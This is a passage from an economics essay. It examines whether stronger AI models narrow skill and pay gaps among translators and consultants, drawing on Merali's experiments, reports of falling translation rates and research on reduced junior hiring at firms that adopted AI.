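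The estimated saving of about 6% in working time per tenfold step is imprecise (p ≈ 0.31). Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 16% saving to a 6% increase, so stronger models may not have saved these people any time. But the result is also consistent with the translation experiment, where the comparable regression on the logarithm of time gave a saving of about 9%.

The paper's headline figure, that each year of model progress cut working time by 8%, looks firmer (p ≈ 0.04). However, this regression includes the people who worked without AI and treats them as if they had used a model from November 2022, so the 8% mixes the effect of having AI at all with the effect of a newer model. The regression on compute leaves those people out, so it is the better guide to what a stronger model adds.

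Surprisingly, which model people used made no detectable difference to the quality of their work (p ≈ 0.85). They averaged about 4.3 with AI, compared with 3.52 without it. For the tasks that needed no outside tools, Merali also had graders score answers that the models wrote on their own. These grades rose by 0.51 points per tenfold step, and the best models averaged above 6.

People improved the drafts of a weak model, whose own answers scored between 3.3 and 3.7, but worsened those of the strongest models, whose own answers scored 5 to 6. Because a grade of 5 doubled their fee, many would have earned more by submitting the model's answer unchanged. Merali suggests that people can only improve on work slightly better than their own. The grades for the models alone come from just 109 answers by eleven models, so the average for any one model is rough, but the upward trend is clear.

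In Noy and Zhang's study, most writers handed in ChatGPT's text with little or no editing, and their grades converged. If people instead edit a good draft down toward their own level, differences in the quality of their work could persist however strong the model gets.

Merali doesn't report a comparison of weaker and stronger workers, although the May 2025 registration listed one among the primary outcomes. Merali planned to give each of 250 people a baseline task to measure ability, followed by three tasks with AI. The December paper covers three of the five planned professions, describes no baseline task and cites the translation study's registration number. It's unclear whether Merali changed the design or ran the comparison and left it out.

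Merali submitted the paper on December 24, 2025, and does not seem to have added the missing results in any later version. In January 2026, Merali repeated the fourfold figure when summarizing both experiments, but that figure comes only from the translators.

### Pay at a fixed price per text

Suppose a client pays $1 for every text, however long it takes. A translator's hourly pay is then

pay per hour = 3,600 ÷ seconds per text

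and the fitted times from Merali's regression give these amounts:

| | Model with 10^24 operations | Model with 10^25 operations | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-skilled | $5.37 | $6.20 | 15% |
| Higher-skilled | $14.32 | $15.75 | 10% |
| Gap | $8.95 | $9.55 | |
| Higher-skilled pay ÷ lower-skilled pay | 2.67 | 2.54 | |

With the stronger model, the slower translators go from about 5.4 to 6.2 texts an hour and the faster ones from about 14.3 to 15.7. This narrows the pay gap as a ratio but widens it in dollars.

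The slower group saves four times as many seconds per text but falls further behind in dollars, because each second saved adds more to hourly output for someone who is already fast. Cutting 23 seconds from a 251-second text makes room for 1.4 more texts an hour, while cutting 89 seconds from a 670-second text makes room for only 0.8. To keep the dollar gap from growing, the slower group would have to save about 140 seconds per text, six times as many as the faster group.

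These amounts depend heavily on the estimate for higher-skilled translators, which is very uncertain. If stronger models don't speed them up at all, their pay stays at $14.32 an hour, and the gap narrows both in dollars (to about $8.10) and as a ratio (to 2.3). The dollar gap would narrow if their true saving were below about 14 seconds per text, and the experiment isn't precise enough to distinguish 14 seconds from 23.

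Calculations from average times also don't show how unevenly the gains may fall within each group. Merali reports that translators earned an average of $1.18 per minute, but someone who took the average time with AI and won every bonus would have earned less than 60 cents per minute. Some very quick translations must have raised the average, and they may also account for a good part of the 16.1% rise in earnings per tenfold step.

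### When the price falls

Some translators' rates have fallen. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a newsletter from June 2026, reports that many agencies now have a machine translate a text and pay a freelancer to correct it, which the trade calls post-editing. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television shows in Czech, told the newspaper that one big agency used to pay $5 per minute of video and cut this to $1.50 for post-editing. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts reported cuts of about 50% in per-word rates.

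Cuts of this size would outweigh the time savings that Merali measured. Access to AI let translators finish about 45% more texts an hour, so if the price per text halved, they would earn 27% less an hour. A subtitler would have to work more than three times as fast to earn as much per hour at Čermoch's new rate as at the old one.

Much smaller price cuts could also cancel the gain from a stronger model. In the $1 example, a 13% cut would erase the slower group's gain, and a 9% cut would erase the faster group's. A price cut also shrinks the pay gap in dollars, even when it leaves slower translators worse off. At 50 cents a text, the gap with the stronger model would be less than $5 an hour, but both groups would earn far less than they did with the weaker model at $1.

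The *Financial Times* quotes only a few translators, but Huxiu's *年轻译员的窄路* (2026), a Chinese article on the shrinking prospects of young translators, gives a similar account. High-end written translation paid 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters in 2017, and typical rates have since fallen to 150 to 200 yuan or less. The article relies on four translators and attributes the decline to the pandemic and departing foreign companies as well as AI.

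Freelance websites may work differently. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that translators' earnings on these sites fell while prices changed little, which suggests that they lost work rather than accepted lower rates. Merali recruited translators from such sites, and working faster doesn't help freelancers who can't get work.

### Why firms may hire fewer juniors

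Experiments on AI and skill usually give everyone the same task, but firms give simple work to beginners and hard work to experienced people. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, use this difference to explain how AI can help juniors more than seniors on any given task and still reduce demand for juniors.

In their model, a firm's tasks run from simple to complex. Juniors do everything below some level of difficulty, and seniors do the rest. AI takes over the simplest tasks completely, and all of these used to belong to juniors. It also makes people faster at the tasks that remain, which changes how much junior labor each one needs:

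labor after AI ÷ labor before AI = ρ · (1 + δ)^(σ − 1)

Here δ is the productivity gain for juniors, and σ measures how easily the firm can replace the output of one task with that of another. The factor ρ is at most 1 and reflects the lower cost of producing the same total output with AI. Suppose juniors become 15% more productive and σ is 0.5, so the firm needs its tasks done in fairly fixed proportions. The formula then gives at most 0.93, so the firm needs at least 7% less junior labor on each remaining task. For example, a firm with a fixed number of contracts to check needs fewer people when each person works faster.

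If AI helps juniors more than it helps seniors, juniors can take over some tasks that used to require a senior. This is how skill compression works in juniors' favor in the model. The size of the effect depends on how quickly the seniors' advantage grows with task difficulty. If it grows quickly, even a large boost from AI shifts few tasks to juniors. The model holds the firm's total output fixed, but cheaper production might bring in more customers, which would raise demand for both groups.

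Hosseini and Lichtinger tested these ideas on résumés and job ads from more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as having adopted generative AI if it had advertised for someone to build the technology into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. Starting in early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, and was about 9% lower after six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at the adopting firms since 2015, and that trend continued. The junior decline came mostly from slower hiring rather than from people leaving.

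Adopting firms are larger and might have cut jobs anyway, so Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm. This removes the effect of anything that affected the whole firm at once, and they again found a drop of about 9%. The job ads partly fit the explanation, since tasks that AI can do became less common in ads for juniors at adopting firms. But senior tasks didn't measurably move into those ads, so there is little sign so far that firms are using AI to give juniors harder work.

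The timing doesn't quite fit the theory, because the decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over soon. If those expectations were too high, the decline could prove temporary. Other research is more mixed. They cite a Danish study that found no effect of adopting AI on earnings or hours, and a study of American survey data that found no systematic difference in employment between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Comparing firms also can't show the total effect on the economy, because juniors turned away by one firm may find work at another.

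Juniors in this study are people in entry-level and junior positions, while Merali's lower-skilled translators are the slower half of a group who all had at least a year of experience. A slow translator with twenty years of experience could keep clients that a fast beginner can't get. The argument about hiring therefore applies to Merali's finding only to the extent that slow translators resemble beginners.

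### Translators' jobs so far

Translators' job prospects began to worsen before language models arrived. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labor markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released its Translate app, and found that translator employment was lower where people used Google Translate more. According to the *Financial Times*, translators' share of American employment is now almost 20% below its peak, and their typical pay has fallen below the average for the whole economy. These figures cover only employees. For freelancers, the newspaper cites an Oxford Internet Institute index of online work, which shows that new translation projects fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch.

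*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarizes research on online labor markets in which demand for writing and translation fell, most sharply for short-term work. Merali's experiment used single paragraphs, which are about as short as translation jobs get, so it measured gains on a kind of work that may be disappearing.

Surveys of translators are more mixed. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British writers' organization, found that more than a third of the translators who responded had lost work to generative AI (*Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*, 2026). But in a survey of 114 Belgian translators, almost as many reported higher turnover in 2024 as lower (*More than a third of translators see their turnover decline*, The Brussels Times). People who have already left the profession are less likely to answer such surveys, so both may understate the losses.

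Some clients now do without a translator. In a Chinese news report, *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, Fan (2026) cites a 2026 survey of China's translation industry, which found that companies deliver nearly 30% of translation tasks entirely by machine and about 40% by post-editing. Merali's results for consultants suggest why this might appeal to clients. On the tasks without outside tools, a client who wanted the best report would have got it directly from one of the strongest models, without paying a consultant. If a client does this, it no longer matters how evenly AI helps the people who might have done the work.

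### Whether AI opens skilled work to more people

More hopefully, stronger models could narrow pay gaps by opening occupations to people with less training. If AI handles the parts of a job that take the most expertise, these people can do the rest. Hosseini and Lichtinger mention this possibility but leave it out of their model. The newcomers would get better jobs than they could have had before, while people already in the occupation would face more competition. Pay within the occupation would then even out partly because experienced workers earn less.

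The *Financial Times* found signs of this in translation. Many experienced translators told the newspaper that they refuse post-editing work, and less experienced people are taking their place. The newsletter contrasts this with programming, where AI has taken over much of the routine typing of code while experienced developers still make the design decisions. In translation, AI took over the creative work of finding the right words, and people now check its output. Whether AI opens an occupation to beginners may therefore depend on which tasks it takes over.

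However, Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, told the *Financial Times* that checking a machine translation well is "two or three times harder" than translating, because a careful editor has to study the original and the machine's version together. If he's right, beginners can enter the trade mainly because clients accept less careful work.

Huxiu reports the opposite, that beginners in China now struggle to get into translation. They used to build up experience on cheap, simple jobs, but those jobs now pay very little, and clients choose translators with years of projects behind them, so newcomers can't get the work that would give them experience. The two accounts may both be true of different parts of the market, with beginners doing cheap post-editing and clients reserving the demanding work for people they trust. Beginners could then enter the trade but would have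 no obvious way to advance.

National figures for China don't show whether stronger models will narrow gaps in pay and employment. Fan reports that the industry's output fell in 2025, while the number of people working in translation was growing by 0.9% a year, to about 6.87 million. More people sharing less revenue would be consistent with translation becoming easier to enter but paying less. But the output figures leave out technology companies that sell AI translation, and the headcount doesn't show how many of these people are new or how much work they get.

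Wage inequality also depends on gaps between occupations, which an experiment on translators can't measure. In *No Great Equalizer*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023) asked 1,041 working-age British adults to improve an angry email, assess two essays on basic income and answer questions about a difficult text. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. ChatGPT narrowed differences in performance within occupations in most cases, but not between occupations or levels of education, and it widened the gap between younger and older people. In the later experiment in Argentina by Cruces and colleagues, AI made the gap between education levels much smaller on a single business problem, so the effect may depend on the task or on how good the model is.
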